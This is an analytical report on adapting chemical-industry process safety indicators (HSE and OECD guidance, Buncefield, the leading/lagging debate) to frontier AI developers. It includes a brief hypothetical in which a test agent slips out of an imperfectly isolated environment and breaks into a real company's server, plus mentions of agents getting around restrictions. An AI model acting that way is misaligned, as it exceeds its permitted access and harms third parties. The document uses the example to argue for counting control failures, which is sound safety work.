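# Leading and lagging process safety indicators for frontier AI developers

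## Why AI developers would need process safety indicators

Process safety is the prevention of major accidents caused by a plant's processes, such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. These accidents are rare at any one plant, and managers need to know whether the defences work before one happens. Process safety indicators combine routine measures of whether the defences are working with counts of smaller incidents in which one failed. An influential guide to choosing them is *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, produced with the chemical industry.

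The guide is written for chemical sites, but HSE expected the method to suit any enterprise that needs a high level of assurance that its systems still operate as intended. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, arguably fit that description. The accidents they most need to prevent would be grave and have not yet happened. Outsiders have begun to score these companies on their safety culture, but there is no record of accidents to check the scores against.

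### Major accidents and everyday injuries

Most injuries at a hazardous plant come from falls, machinery and vehicle crashes, which are matters of personal safety rather than process safety. Hopkins (2009) points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that injury statistics therefore mostly reflect how well a company handles everyday hazards. He adds that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often baggage handlers and other staff get hurt. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable injury record but managed its major hazards poorly, and it exploded. BP also relied on counts of days lost to injury before the explosion at its Texas City refinery.

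An AI developer could make the same mistake with different metrics. Offensive or mistaken chatbot answers are frequent and easy to count, but a company could reduce them for years without learning anything about whether a thief could copy its best model.

### Barriers with holes in them

HSE uses the term "risk control system" (here shortened to "control") for a part of safety management that deals with a specific risk or activity, such as inspection and maintenance, or the approval of changes to the plant. Several controls are usually meant to prevent the same accident. At the chemical storage site in HSE's worked example, four controls are meant to prevent a tank from being overfilled: staff competence, operating procedures, instruments and alarms, and communication.

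*Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains how controls fail together by comparing an organisation's layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. Such conditions, like an alarm nobody trusts or an understaffed shift, can go unnoticed for years. Reason thinks latent conditions are the better target because an organisation can find and repair them before anything goes wrong,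 whereas the specific form of an active failure is hard to predict.

Failures of individual barriers can be common enough to measure even when accidents are too rare to count. Suppose a plant calls on three barriers a thousand times a year, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. An accident, which requires all three to fail together, happens about once in a thousand years, but at least one barrier fails on about thirty occasions a year. The plant can count all of these failures only if it checks the second and third barriers even when the first one holds.

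The assumption that the layers fail independently is weak, because one cause, such as a staff shortage, can open holes in every layer at once and make the accident much more likely than the multiplication suggests. Critics have called Reason's model too simple and too static for complex systems, although *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, concedes that the metaphor keeps spreading because it is so clear. HSE adopts the model but cautions that a serious failing in a single critical barrier may be enough to cause a major accident.

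### Safety culture and how people measure it

If one cause can weaken every barrier, it makes sense to look for what the barriers have in common. This is usually called safety culture, meaning the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). The agency's current definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to characteristics and attitudes that give safety the attention it warrants "as an overriding priority". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls safety culture one of the most important human factors in preventing catastrophe, and says that in a strong safety culture people see safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work.

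Safety culture is harder to measure than to define. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends combining questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, document reviews and observation of people at work. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use similar methods, and their procedure assigns two assessors to make structured observations of selected work. As an IAEA leaflet explains, behaviour is only the visible part of a culture, and assessors have to infer the shared assumptions behind it. The 2016 guide warns that when an assessment focuses on finding faults, people become defensive and the assessment captures only superficial aspects of the culture.

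The scores available for AI developers are even cruder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on what their published safety documents contain. It gave xAI 50% for risk culture because the company's framework mentions surveys of employees. The survey collects employees' projections of future AI developments, such as benchmark results, which have little to do with how anyone treats safety under pressure. xAI got 75% for "speak-up culture" because it promised anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. Those promises may be valuable, but reading documents cannot establish whether an engineer at the company would stop a launch.

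Companies also risk treating culture as a component they can install. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, argues that culture performs no safety actions itself but affects which actions people regard as available and legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one. If that is right, the effects of a good culture should be visible in the controls. People would complete checks and report and repair faults, and the controls would fail less often.

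### The missing outcome

A safety culture score is useful to the extent that it predicts safety. Other things being equal, companies with higher scores should go on to have fewer major accidents. The nuclear industry has past accidents to study, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the IAEA says weak safety culture contributed to both. No AI developer has had an accident on that scale, so records of major accidents cannot show which ranking of developers by culture score is right, and nobody should wait for a catastrophe to find out.

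Hopkins argues that an indicator should count events that occur often enough in the measurement period to give a meaningful rate. A regulator can use deaths across a whole industry as a measure of safety because there are enough of them. A single site may go many years without a death, so its managers have to count something more frequent. Even the entire AI industry has no catastrophes to count, so AI developers have to measure smaller events.

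The candidates are intermediate failures, in which a control fails without causing major harm. HSE takes them seriously because the difference between a minor and a catastrophic outcome is often "purely down to chance". For example, a leak from a failed valve may or may not ignite, but the condition of the valve is the same either way. If chance determines the outcome, the failure is better evidence about the control than the outcome is, and a company that investigates only failures with bad outcomes misses most of that evidence.

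HSE calls a count of these failures a lagging indicator. A failure counts even if it hurt no one and damaged nothing, as long as a significant control did not deliver its intended safety outcome. HSE pairs this count with a leading indicator, a routine measure of whether the key parts of the same control are being carried out and are working. It calls reading the two together dual assurance. Checking a staff survey against failure counts goes beyond HSE's scheme, because culture affects many controls at once while each HSE pair concerns a single one. This is a reasonable step, but it requires failure counts from several controls and evidence that the failures correlate with the accidents people fear.

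That evidence is harder to get than it may seem, because many small mishaps have nothing to do with large ones. Hopkins cites another safety researcher, Hale, on the Heinrich triangle, a diagram relating minor accidents to major ones that is commonly misread to mean that the minor ones are precursors of the major. A sprained ankle, for example, is not a precursor of an explosion. A failure is a precursor only if it occurs in a control that stands between the hazard and the catastrophe. Some warnings also can't be turned into a metric. Before the Longford explosion, the plant had an unusual cold temperature incident that should have alarmed its managers into acting at once, though nobody could have computed a rate from it.

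### What could go wrong at an AI developer

An AI developer's hazardous activities, which include training and testing models, are less visible than a tank farm. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines what the model does. The model's abilities and tendencies emerge from this process instead of being written in by engineers, so it can come out with a dangerous skill that nobody intended or a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. Testing is supposed to find these problems, but a test can miss an ability the model has, and a test of a dangerous skill can itself do damage if the model's actions reach the outside world.

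Developers also use their models internally as agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools and limited supervision. An agent with access to the company's code and computers can exceed its instructions long before any customer uses the model. After release, the model's users include people who want help with a cyberattack, and the company relies on refusals, filters and monitoring to stop them. Finally, a thief who copies the model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards.

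*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, lists similar risks. It includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and breaches of information security, and adds social effects such as addiction to AI. The paper stresses that even a model that a company never deploys externally can cause harm, so it recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation and its decisions as well as its products.

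### A petrol tank and a sealed test

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Two devices guarded against an overflow. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and set off alarms as it rose, and a separate switch, set higher, was meant to close the valves automatically. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level and none of the gauge's alarms could sound. The switch could not work either, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in position, and the installers, who apparently thought the padlock was for preventing tampering, had not fitted it. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. A vapour cloud spread and exploded shortly after six.

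The explosion injured more than 40 people and killed nobody. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major accident hazards, notes that the harm might have been greater if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The site had also been lucky to avoid an accident earlier, as the gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle again. The defects log did not record the repeated failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

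Each of those occasions was an intermediate failure. HSE's worked example for a chemical storage site includes an indicator that would have recorded them, a count of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to operate as designed. A count of tests completed on time would not have revealed the problem with the switch, because staff did test it periodically but could leave the lever in the wrong position afterwards. The two barriers were also not independent, since the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, which was often inoperable. Buncefield does not prove that counting faults prevents explosions. It is famous because it ended badly, and a single case cannot show how many sticking gauges never lead to an accident.

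A hypothetical AI developer tests how well a new agent can break into computers. The test environment is supposed to be isolated from the internet, but an engineer has left a route open by mistake. The agent uses it to download a harmless piece of software. Somebody notices, ends the session and restarts the test without finding the cause. A month later the route is still open, and the agent, instructed to break into a practice server, finds a real company's server and breaks into that instead. The same control failed both times, but a developer that records only harm would have no record of the first failure. Counting breaches of isolation would have given it a month's warning.

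### Where the chemical analogy runs out

Petrol is a stable, well-characterised hazard, and engineers know how much of it a tank holds, although the Buncefield explosion was more violent than anyone could reasonably have anticipated from the knowledge of the time. An AI model's capabilities, however, change with each training run, which changes the damage that could result from a given gap in a barrier. An open network route that mattered little with a weak agent may matter a great deal with its successor. A developer could halve its count of isolation failures over a year in which the danger of each one grew tenfold. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings on AI systems may become misleading within days or weeks, and failure counts from an older model carry the same risk.

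*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews what AI researchers borrow from nuclear policy, finds them fairly optimistic about adapting established safety regulation. It also lists difficulties specific to AI, including that models are black boxes and that the goals of safety may be ambiguous. Ambiguous goals make indicators hard to define. HSE says a company must first state what success looks like for each control, because otherwise it cannot tell when the control has failed. "The petrol stays in the tank" is such a statement. "The weights stay on the company's servers" and "the agent stays inside the test environment" are nearly as good. "The model has the right goals" does not qualify, at least until someone can say what observation would count against it.

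Chance also plays a different role. Unlike petrol, people who want to steal a model's weights search for gaps in the safeguards, and an agent trying to finish a task may find a way around a restriction that its developers thought secure. The odds that gaps in several safeguards line up and lead to a serious incident therefore depend on how good the intruder or agent is at finding them. A year without incidents is weaker evidence that controls on theft and agents work than it would be for a gauge, because the next intruder or model may be better at finding gaps.

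## How the HSE and OECD guidance builds paired indicators

HSE and the chemical industry began developing indicators together after the official report on the major incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland. Their guide assumes that a company already has a safety management system and needs to know whether it works. HSE observes that senior managers are often surprised when a major accident exposes a broken control, because they believed the control was working as designed. Audits can be too far apart to catch a rapid decline, and some only check that the right systems exist. Indicators fill the gap between occasional audits and more frequent workplace inspections.

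The guide is voluntary, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. HSE still offers the 2006 text for free on a page it updated in August 2025.

The method has six steps. A company sets up a team, decides which accidents the indicators should cover, lists its controls and gives each a lagging indicator, picks out the critical parts of each control and gives them leading indicators, arranges to collect the data, and reviews the results.

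### From accidents to controls

Someone, usually a safety professional, has to champion the work. HSE recommends involving employees who know from experience how systems deteriorate. Senior managers take part from the start because they are the main users of the results and will have to act on them.

The team then asks what could go wrong in each part of the business and what the immediate cause would be. A pipe might fail because of wear, corrosion, damage, excessive pressure or fire. For each cause, the team can ask which control guards against it. For example, planned inspection and maintenance should catch worn parts before they fail.

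HSE's worked example is a chemical storage business with two tank farms of 80 tanks each. Ships deliver petrol, methanol, sulphuric acid and other liquids to a jetty, pipelines carry them to the tanks, and customers' drivers load them into road tankers. Leaks and fires could happen at any of these stages. The example traces them to seven causes: the five above, overfilling, and accidental releases, such as when someone leaves a valve open. The team then uses a grid of causes against controls to decide which controls matter most. They choose ten, including staff competence, which helps guard against all seven causes.

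Working back from accidents also keeps the number of indicators down. HSE warns that busy managers quickly lose interest in a long list. It considers monitoring a few critical controls enough for an overview, provided that a problem in one prompts a wider review. Large companies can use traffic-light ratings to report results up the hierarchy, marking a site red if any of its plants is red.

### The failure count comes first

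For each control, the company writes down the result the control should achieve, which HSE calls the desired safety outcome. For inspection and maintenance, the outcome could be that no safety-critical equipment fails because its components wear out. The outcome is often hard to state for a control that has existed for years, so the guide suggests asking why the company has the control and what would happen without it.

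The lagging indicator follows from that statement. HSE prefers counting failures to counting successes because success should be normal, and counting it would give managers too much data. The company should investigate every failure and apply the lessons across the organisation.

The team chooses leading indicators only after it has defined what failure means, because otherwise it would struggle to tell a critical activity from one that is merely easy to measure. A control has too many parts to measure them all, so the team looks for activities that staff must get right every time, that tend to deteriorate, or that staff perform most often. It then finds a routine measure for each critical part, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule.

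Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the level at which senior management must hear about a problem. For overdue maintenance, the company might set the tolerance at zero, so that one late job counts as a deviation, or it might allow some late jobs. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance, so that managers decide when to step in. A maintenance supervisor could easily set it just above the usual backlog. Lagging indicators don't need a tolerance because the company investigates every failure.

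Ideally, one person collects all the data and warns others when an indicator crosses its tolerance. Managers receive a single sheet that shows how each lagging indicator relates to its leading ones. Most of the data is usually already in quality or efficiency records. Every few years the company checks that the indicators still match its main risks, because new processes, redesigned equipment or staff cuts can make old indicators meaningless. It may also find that a tolerance is too strict or too lenient.

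### Choosing indicators for a tank farm

HSE discards most of the candidate indicators. For inspection and maintenance at the tank farms, it starts with five possible lagging indicators and four possible leading ones, then keeps one lagging and two leading, the most it allows for any control.

| Candidate | Type | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected leaks caused by failed hoses, couplings, pumps, valves, pipes, tanks or instruments | Lagging | Kept: covers the widest range of equipment where problems are likely |
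| Leaks caused by blocked tank vents | Lagging | Dropped: the count of tank failures can include them |
| Fires or explosions caused by static electricity | Lagging | Dropped: rare, and the cause is hard to confirm |
| Fires or explosions caused by faulty electrical equipment in hazardous areas | Lagging | Dropped: too rare to be of much use |
| Fires or explosions in which detection or firefighting equipment failed | Lagging | Dropped: rare, and a better fit for the emergency arrangements |
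| Percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when staff inspect or test it | Leading | Kept: shows how reliable the equipment is |
| Percentage of maintenance actions completed on time | Leading | Kept: shows any backlog of known faults |
| Percentage of inspections completed on schedule | Leading | Dropped: the condition of the equipment is much closer to the desired outcome |
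| Percentage of fault-trend reviews completed on schedule | Leading | Dropped: a review does not show that anyone is fixing the faults |

Three of the four discarded lagging indicators count fires or explosions, which are too rare to give a useful rate, whereas leaks are frequent enough to reveal a decline in time to act. Similarly, for emergency arrangements, the site counts the parts of the emergency procedure that do not work as designed instead of trying to measure how well its response limits the damage from a major accident.

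Many companies track whether inspections happen on schedule, and HSE uses this as an example earlier in the guide. But a site could inspect every hose on time and find half of them cracked. The percentage of equipment that performs to specification is more informative, and calculating it still requires inspections. However, a site could score well by inspecting only its newest hoses.

For instruments and alarms, the example instead uses a lagging indicator that counts devices that fail either in use or during testing. One of the leading indicators is the percentage of tests completed on schedule. The two make sense as a pair because a low count of failures found by testing means little if staff have stopped testing. However, Hopkins criticises the example as inconsistent, because a fault that staff find by testing a hose affects a leading indicator, while a fault that they find by testing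 an alarm affects a lagging one.

Many of the lagging indicators are also reliable only if investigators correctly identify the cause. Three of them count product transfers that did not go as planned, and they differ only in whether the cause was staff who lacked the necessary knowledge, a faulty procedure or a breakdown in communication. If a new operator misreads a vague instruction and nobody corrects him, the transfer could be counted under any of the three.

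The finished set has nine lagging and 15 leading indicators for nine controls. The tenth control, the earth bonding that prevents static sparks, has none because maintenance inspections should already cover it. HSE also drops one-off checks, such as whether a new procedure is clear, because there is nothing to monitor afterwards. Checks after a change to the plant are important and fairly easy to count, but the team leaves them out to keep the set manageable. It keeps the percentage of changes authorised in advance, because retrospective approvals show where haste may have created danger.

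### When the two halves disagree

A pair of indicators is most useful when one shows a problem and the other does not. Suppose repairs at the tank farm are often late but nothing leaks. HSE says the company's leading indicators are probably too far removed from whatever prevents the leaks. For instance, a company might track how many employees have completed induction training when safety depends on their competence in a particular task.

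Suppose that inspections and repairs are on target but leaks keep happening. If the leading indicators are closely linked to the control, HSE concludes that the control itself is probably ineffective. For example, staff may be checking the hoses for cracks when the leaks come from the couplings.

The first of these readings is too favorable to a company with few failures, which may just have been lucky. If leaks occur independently, a site that averages two a year will have none in about one year in seven. Managers who saw late repairs and no leaks in such a year could wrongly conclude that the repairs didn't matter.

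The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Industry* (2008) draws heavily on HSE's method. When a company's activity (leading) indicators are poor but its outcome indicators are good, the OECD says the company may be measuring the wrong activity, or other factors may have so far prevented the poor performance from causing harm. When activity indicators are good but outcome indicators are poor, the OECD tells companies to re-examine the activity indicators, whereas HSE suspects that the risk control is ineffective. The two views are compatible, since HSE's diagnosis applies only once the company knows that its leading indicators are relevant.

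One of the OECD's fictional examples shows why a company may need to investigate both an indicator and the safety measure it tracks. A small firm that mixes specialty chemicals finds that all its operators know about new and modified procedures, yet the number of incidents involving procedures hardly changes. Spot checks reveal that operators do not always follow the procedures. In interviews, they tell the safety manager that some procedures conflict with others or require instruments that some tanks lack. The operators have invented workarounds to meet production targets, and almost all of the incidents involve these workarounds. Awareness of the procedures was a poor indicator, and some of the procedures were also faulty.

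### The OECD's seven steps and its metrics

The HSE and OECD guidance influenced each other. The OECD began work in 1998 and published an interim version in 2003, which volunteers from industry, public authorities and communities then tried out. HSE and the chemical industry took the interim version into account when writing their own guide. In 2008 the OECD added a chapter of seven steps based on HSE's six. Most of the 2003 text remains as a long menu of indicators.

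The OECD uses outcome indicators, which it equates with lagging indicators, and activities indicators, which it equates with leading indicators. An outcome indicator measures whether safety work is achieving its desired result, but not why. An activities indicator measures whether the company is doing what it believes necessary to reduce risk, which may explain the result.

The OECD's sequence is almost the same as HSE's. A company forms a team, identifies its main concerns, chooses outcome indicators, chooses activities indicators, collects and reports the data, acts on the findings, and evaluates the programme. The OECD makes acting on the findings a separate step, while HSE includes it in the steps for setting indicators. The OECD also warns that, at the second step, many companies ask what they can measure instead of what they should. It advises them to decide what to monitor before discussing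 how, and not to choose indicators because they make the company look good.

The largest addition is the advice on metrics, which turn an indicator such as "staff competence" into a number. An annex walks through what the company wants to measure, how it will collect the data, what type of data this produces and what kind of metric suits the decision. A descriptive metric gives a count or percentage at one point in time. A threshold metric compares that figure with a tolerance, and a trended metric follows it over time. The same data can serve several purposes, so a safety officer might see each deviation while directors see a quarterly total.

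Trends can mislead if the amount of activity changes. When production falls sharply, incidents may fall too even though the plant is no safer, so the OECD suggests dividing the number of incidents by production. A fictional chemical manufacturer applies the same idea to changes in its equipment, processes and staff. A shift manager has noticed that incidents attributed to poorly managed change tend to rise with the number of changes, so the company divides the number of these incidents by the number of changes.

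The manufacturer also tracks three activity indicators: the percentage of people requesting changes who have been trained, how often they have to resubmit a request, and the average number of requests per reviewer. After a year, everyone has been trained and resubmissions are down, but there are still too many incidents. The average workload has stayed fairly constant, but the team learns that a reviewer has retired and left his work to the others, who now have fewer resubmissions and more new requests. The average didn't show this change, so the team starts tracking each reviewer separately, and the plant manager assigns a junior engineer to the less critical requests.

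### Indicators from the OECD menu

The menu covers six areas, from general policy to the investigation of accidents. Each subject in it has a target, one or more outcome indicators and a longer list of activities indicators. The OECD does not intend the menu as a checklist, and suggests that a company cover perhaps a dozen subjects at most. These are some of the indicators for four subjects:

| Subject | Outcome indicators | Activities indicators |
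|---|---|---|
| Safety leadership | Extent to which employees trust management's information on chemical risks; extent to which their suggestions and complaints improve safety; extent to which managers correct behaviour that conflicts with the safety policy | Do managers visit the shop floor? Does safety clearly take priority over operational goals when they conflict? Can employees act for safety reasons without fearing the consequences? |
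| Research and development | Safety reviews relative to the number of laboratory experiments; average risk index of new processes that move to pilot or commercial scale; support for outside safety research | Are there procedures for scaling up from the laboratory? Do staff treat new substances with unknown properties as hazardous? Do they document gaps in their knowledge during scale-up? |
| Management of change | Incidents caused by failure to manage change; percentage of change requests processed as emergencies; extent to which changes follow the procedures | Does a responsible person approve each step before the next begins? Do people independent of the proposal assess the risk? Do the rules cover temporary changes and changes in staffing? |
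| Near-miss reporting | Extent to which staff report relevant incidents; number of automatic emergency shutdowns; extent to which lessons from incidents lead to change | Are there definitions of reportable events? Can employees report without fear of punishment? Do they have a history of reporting their own mistakes? |

The outcome column is broader than HSE's lagging indicators. For instance, it includes the number of safety reviews per experiment, which would be a leading indicator in HSE's scheme. That number measures whether researchers did the safety work, but a laboratory with many reviews could still have many accidents. For a lagging indicator of research safety, a company would have to count something that went wrong, such as experiments that produced a dangerous reaction the review had not predicted.

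The percentage of emergency changes is also not a count of failures, since safety may require an urgent change. A rising percentage would still be worth investigating because it suggests that problems are arising faster than the normal planning process can handle them. In the same part of the menu, the OECD is particularly concerned about new technology that goes straight from the laboratory to commercial scale.

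The OECD wants companies to have as few near misses as possible but to report as many as possible of those that occur, and it acknowledges that people tend not to report events without consequences. An increase in reports could therefore mean that the plant is getting more dangerous or that employees are more willing to report. Automatic shutdowns are easier to interpret because the equipment can log them without anyone having to report them. Unless it was a false alarm, each shutdown suggests that the last barrier worked after something earlier went wrong.

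Many of the OECD's activities indicators are yes-or-no questions, but the OECD does not expect companies to use them in that form. The answer to "Does management act on employees' suggestions?" would be the same whether management acted on two suggestions or 200. Counting the suggestions it acted on would show a change.

### Where culture fits

HSE always pairs checks on a specific control with failures of that same control. Culture is not one of the controls in its worked example, and none of the 24 indicators measures it. Staff competence comes closest, but even there the leading indicator is the percentage of staff involved in product transfers who have the required competence, and the lagging indicator is the number of transfers that went wrong because someone lacked that competence.

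The OECD gives culture much more weight. It says the most important factor in a safe workplace is that all employees believe safety is critical, and it holds management responsible for creating the culture that sustains this belief. Its culture indicators are mainly in the sections on leadership, personnel and general management. They include employees' trust in management, their satisfaction with safety at the company, whether they think they have enough staff and materials for safety-critical tasks, and how many safety proposals they make.

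All of these are outcome indicators. The OECD treats trust and satisfaction as results that good management should produce, and compares them with activities such as training and managers' visits to the shop floor. Using a culture survey as a leading indicator and pairing it with process failures would therefore extend the OECD's guidance as well as HSE's, because the OECD treats what the survey measures as an outcome.

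This has some precedent. *Brief overview of Safety Performance Indicators Guidance*, a 2018 presentation by Wood for the European Commission's research service, lists safety culture among the leading indicators of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. The OECD's personnel section also comes close to making a link with process failures, since one of its outcome indicators is the extent to which incidents stem from problems with staffing, training or competence.

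A company that tried the extension would need to handle the survey data carefully. The OECD points out that answers on a scale can be put in order but are not evenly spaced, so the step from "not clear" to "somewhat clear" may be larger or smaller than the next one up, which an average score can hide. Staff turnover can also shift the results even if nobody changes their mind. The company can address this by surveying the same group of employees repeatedly.

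Mismatches would also be harder to interpret. When a single control keeps failing although its leading indicators are good, HSE's table points to the control. If a company has an excellent culture score and frequent failures, the survey may be asking the wrong questions, employees may be giving the answers management wants, or conscientious people may be working with badly designed controls, like the operators with their impossible procedures. The score alone cannot show which explanation is correct. The company would still need leading indicators for each control, and could add the culture survey to HSE's pairs.

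## The dispute over what counts as leading or lagging

Safety specialists have never agreed on which indicators are "leading", meaning that they warn of trouble, and which are "lagging", meaning that they record it afterwards. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, set out the problem in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, and in 2009 the journal *Safety Science* published a special issue of responses. Anyone who wants to check a culture survey at an AI developer against control failures faces the same problem, because they first have to decide which failures to count.

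### What "lagging" meant after Texas City

Hopkins begins with the Baker panel, which reviewed BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion and criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks BP's real mistake was to rely on a measure of personal safety. The indicator the panel recommended to BP as most important was itself a lagging one, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries.

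He then tests several meanings the panel seems to give "lagging". If lagging indicators measure harm, then leaks and failed alarms don't belong among them, yet the panel lists both. If they measure failures of any kind, they should include breaches of procedure and equipment operating outside its safe limits, which specialists don't usually call lagging. The panel also complains that lagging indicators prompt corrections only after an accident. But at a refinery with hundreds of leaks a year, a falling count would be good evidence that safety management is improving now.

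The panel's remaining suggestion is that leading indicators come from planned checks and lagging ones from unwanted events. Hopkins points out that planned checks can measure either effort, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, or the condition of the equipment, such as the percentage that fails inspection. The panel's examples all measure effort, and a plant that has fallen behind on inspections may still have equipment in perfect order.

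### Three kinds of measure, sorted three ways

HSE's guide includes activity measures, test failures and failures in use, which Hopkins labels A, B and C. Failures in use are faults revealed by an unexpected incident. Hopkins finds that HSE sorts the three kinds into leading and lagging indicators in three incompatible ways.

HSE formally defines leading indicators as those that identify holes in a control during routine checks, and lagging indicators as those that reveal holes after an incident. This definition doesn't cover activity measures, although HSE treats them as leading in most of its examples. HSE also describes leading indicators as inputs and lagging indicators as outcomes. By that standard, an alarm failing a test is as much a lagging indicator as an alarm failing in use, because in both cases the plant has been running with a faulty alarm.

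| Kind of measure | Example | By HSE's definition | By most of HSE's examples | By input and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity measure (A) | Proportion of alarm tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| Test failure (B) | Proportion of alarms that fail during testing | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failure in use (C) | Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

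Whether test failures count as leading or lagging can change the conclusion that managers draw from a pair of indicators. Suppose a site does 98% of its alarm tests on time, one alarm in eight fails its test, and no alarm fails in use. If test failures are leading, the site has a poor leading indicator and a good lagging one, and HSE advises asking whether the leading indicator is relevant. If they are lagging, the site has a good leading indicator and a poor lagging one, which HSE reads as a sign that the control is ineffective. The second reading is better here because one alarm in eight might not have worked if the site had needed it, and the lack of failures in use may only mean that the site rarely needed its alarms.

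Hopkins sees little point in defining "leading" and "lagging" precisely. The companies he studied were actively looking for process safety indicators but made no systematic use of the distinction. They tracked late maintenance, unplanned shutdowns, failed tests, leaks and the bypassing of safety devices. He cares whether an indicator measures how well a control is working.

### Counting as close to harm as possible

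Hopkins ranks failures in use as the best of the three kinds of indicator because each one brings the plant closer to a major accident. If they happen often enough to give a rate, the company's top priority should be to reduce it. If they are too rare, the company should look upstream at the activities that keep the control in place, but "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences".

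His example is Chinese coal mining, which he says was killing well over 10,000 miners a year. If the industry increased the number of safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that the mines had become safer. The number of audits would be a useful measure of safety only if there were too few deaths to calculate a meaningful death rate.

Whether an event is too rare to estimate its rate depends on how many sites one looks at, which Hopkins calls a zoom effect. Suppose a serious fire happens at a typical site once in 20 years. The site will have no fire in about 95% of years, and if its risk doubled, it would still have none in about 90%. A year without a fire is therefore almost no evidence that the site is safe. A regulator watching 200 such sites would expect ten fires a year and could begin to estimate a rate.

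Even with an expected ten fires a year, chance alone will produce five or fewer in about one year in 15 if the fires are independent, so a regulator who sees the number halve can't yet conclude that safety has improved. If the expected number were 100, a fall to 50 would almost never happen by chance. Hopkins doesn't say how many events are enough, and there is no sharp cutoff, because detecting a smaller change takes more events.

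Pooling records across companies helps less with AI developers because only a handful of them train frontier models. It might give five or ten times as many events as one company has, compared with 200 times in the example. A pooled count also can't show which company is safer, which someone comparing culture scores needs to know. They would instead have to count failures that come earlier in the chain of events leading to an accident and are common enough to count within each company.

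### The replies

In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, Mazri (2024) counts more than 20 contributions to the debate. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson defended the distinction but disagreed about its meaning. Woods and Wreathall wanted to discuss something more important, and Wreathall called his contribution "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Hale and others thought the same indicator could be leading or lagging depending on the context. A leak, for example, comes after a maintenance failure but before an explosion.

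A harder problem is how to tell whether an indicator predicts safety. *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012), written for the Dutch public health institute, discusses several of the replies on this point. Grote argued that prediction requires sound knowledge of cause and effect. Ale warned that an accident alone does not show how good a plant or its management is, because accidents can happen even when everything works as intended.

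Webb described a practical substitute for a causal model. His team asked people at a plant what made them uncomfortable about process safety, and accepted a weakness only if the person could give an example from their own experience of how it had created a risk. Bellamy and Sol consider this a valid approach when no better model exists. It might suit AI developers, whose engineers probably know of weak points that no published model of accidents includes.

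Hopkins answered his critics in *Reply to comments* (2009). As Mazri summarises it, he divided the competing definitions into two groups. Under relativist definitions, like HSE's, an indicator is leading or lagging in relation to a particular control. Absolutist definitions use one dividing point for the whole plant, usually the escape of hazardous material, with leading indicators before it and lagging indicators after it. The sticking gauge at Buncefield was a lagging indicator under the relativist definition, since a control on the tank's level had failed, but a leading one under the absolutist definition, since no petrol had yet escaped. Hopkins found that people applied neither definition consistently.

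The relativist version suits AI developers better. The absolutist version requires a single event that separates the causes of an accident from its consequences, and AI has several candidates, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's escape from its test environment. Each involves different controls, and counting one type of event may reveal nothing about the others.

### An author of the HSE guide responds

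Ian Travers, who helped to write HSE's guide, also thinks the information matters more than the label, and that the resulting action matters most. But in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, Travers (2016) objects to calling near misses leading, which companies often do because near misses come before a major accident. He thinks the near-miss category itself makes these events easy to dismiss as unimportant or lucky. He wants companies to call them "adverse system outcomes" and treat them as important lagging indicators, because each one is the unwanted result of a control that failed.

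Travers gives the example of a tank with a level gauge, alarms and an automatic cut-off. He defines success as keeping the level within its normal range, so a level that rises too high counts as a failure even if it stays below the alarm. Most people would say the system has worked if the tank doesn't overflow, or perhaps if the alarm sounds in time. Travers's definition gives the company a chance to correct the filling system before an occasion when the alarm doesn't work. He also considers the ordinary gauge as critical to safety as the cut-off, although people tend to reserve "critical" for the last line of defence.

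Counting such small deviations would produce more data than HSE's original scheme, in which a company investigates every failure. Travers therefore asks companies to decide how much deviation from the intended outcome they will accept, which in effect gives lagging indicators a tolerance.

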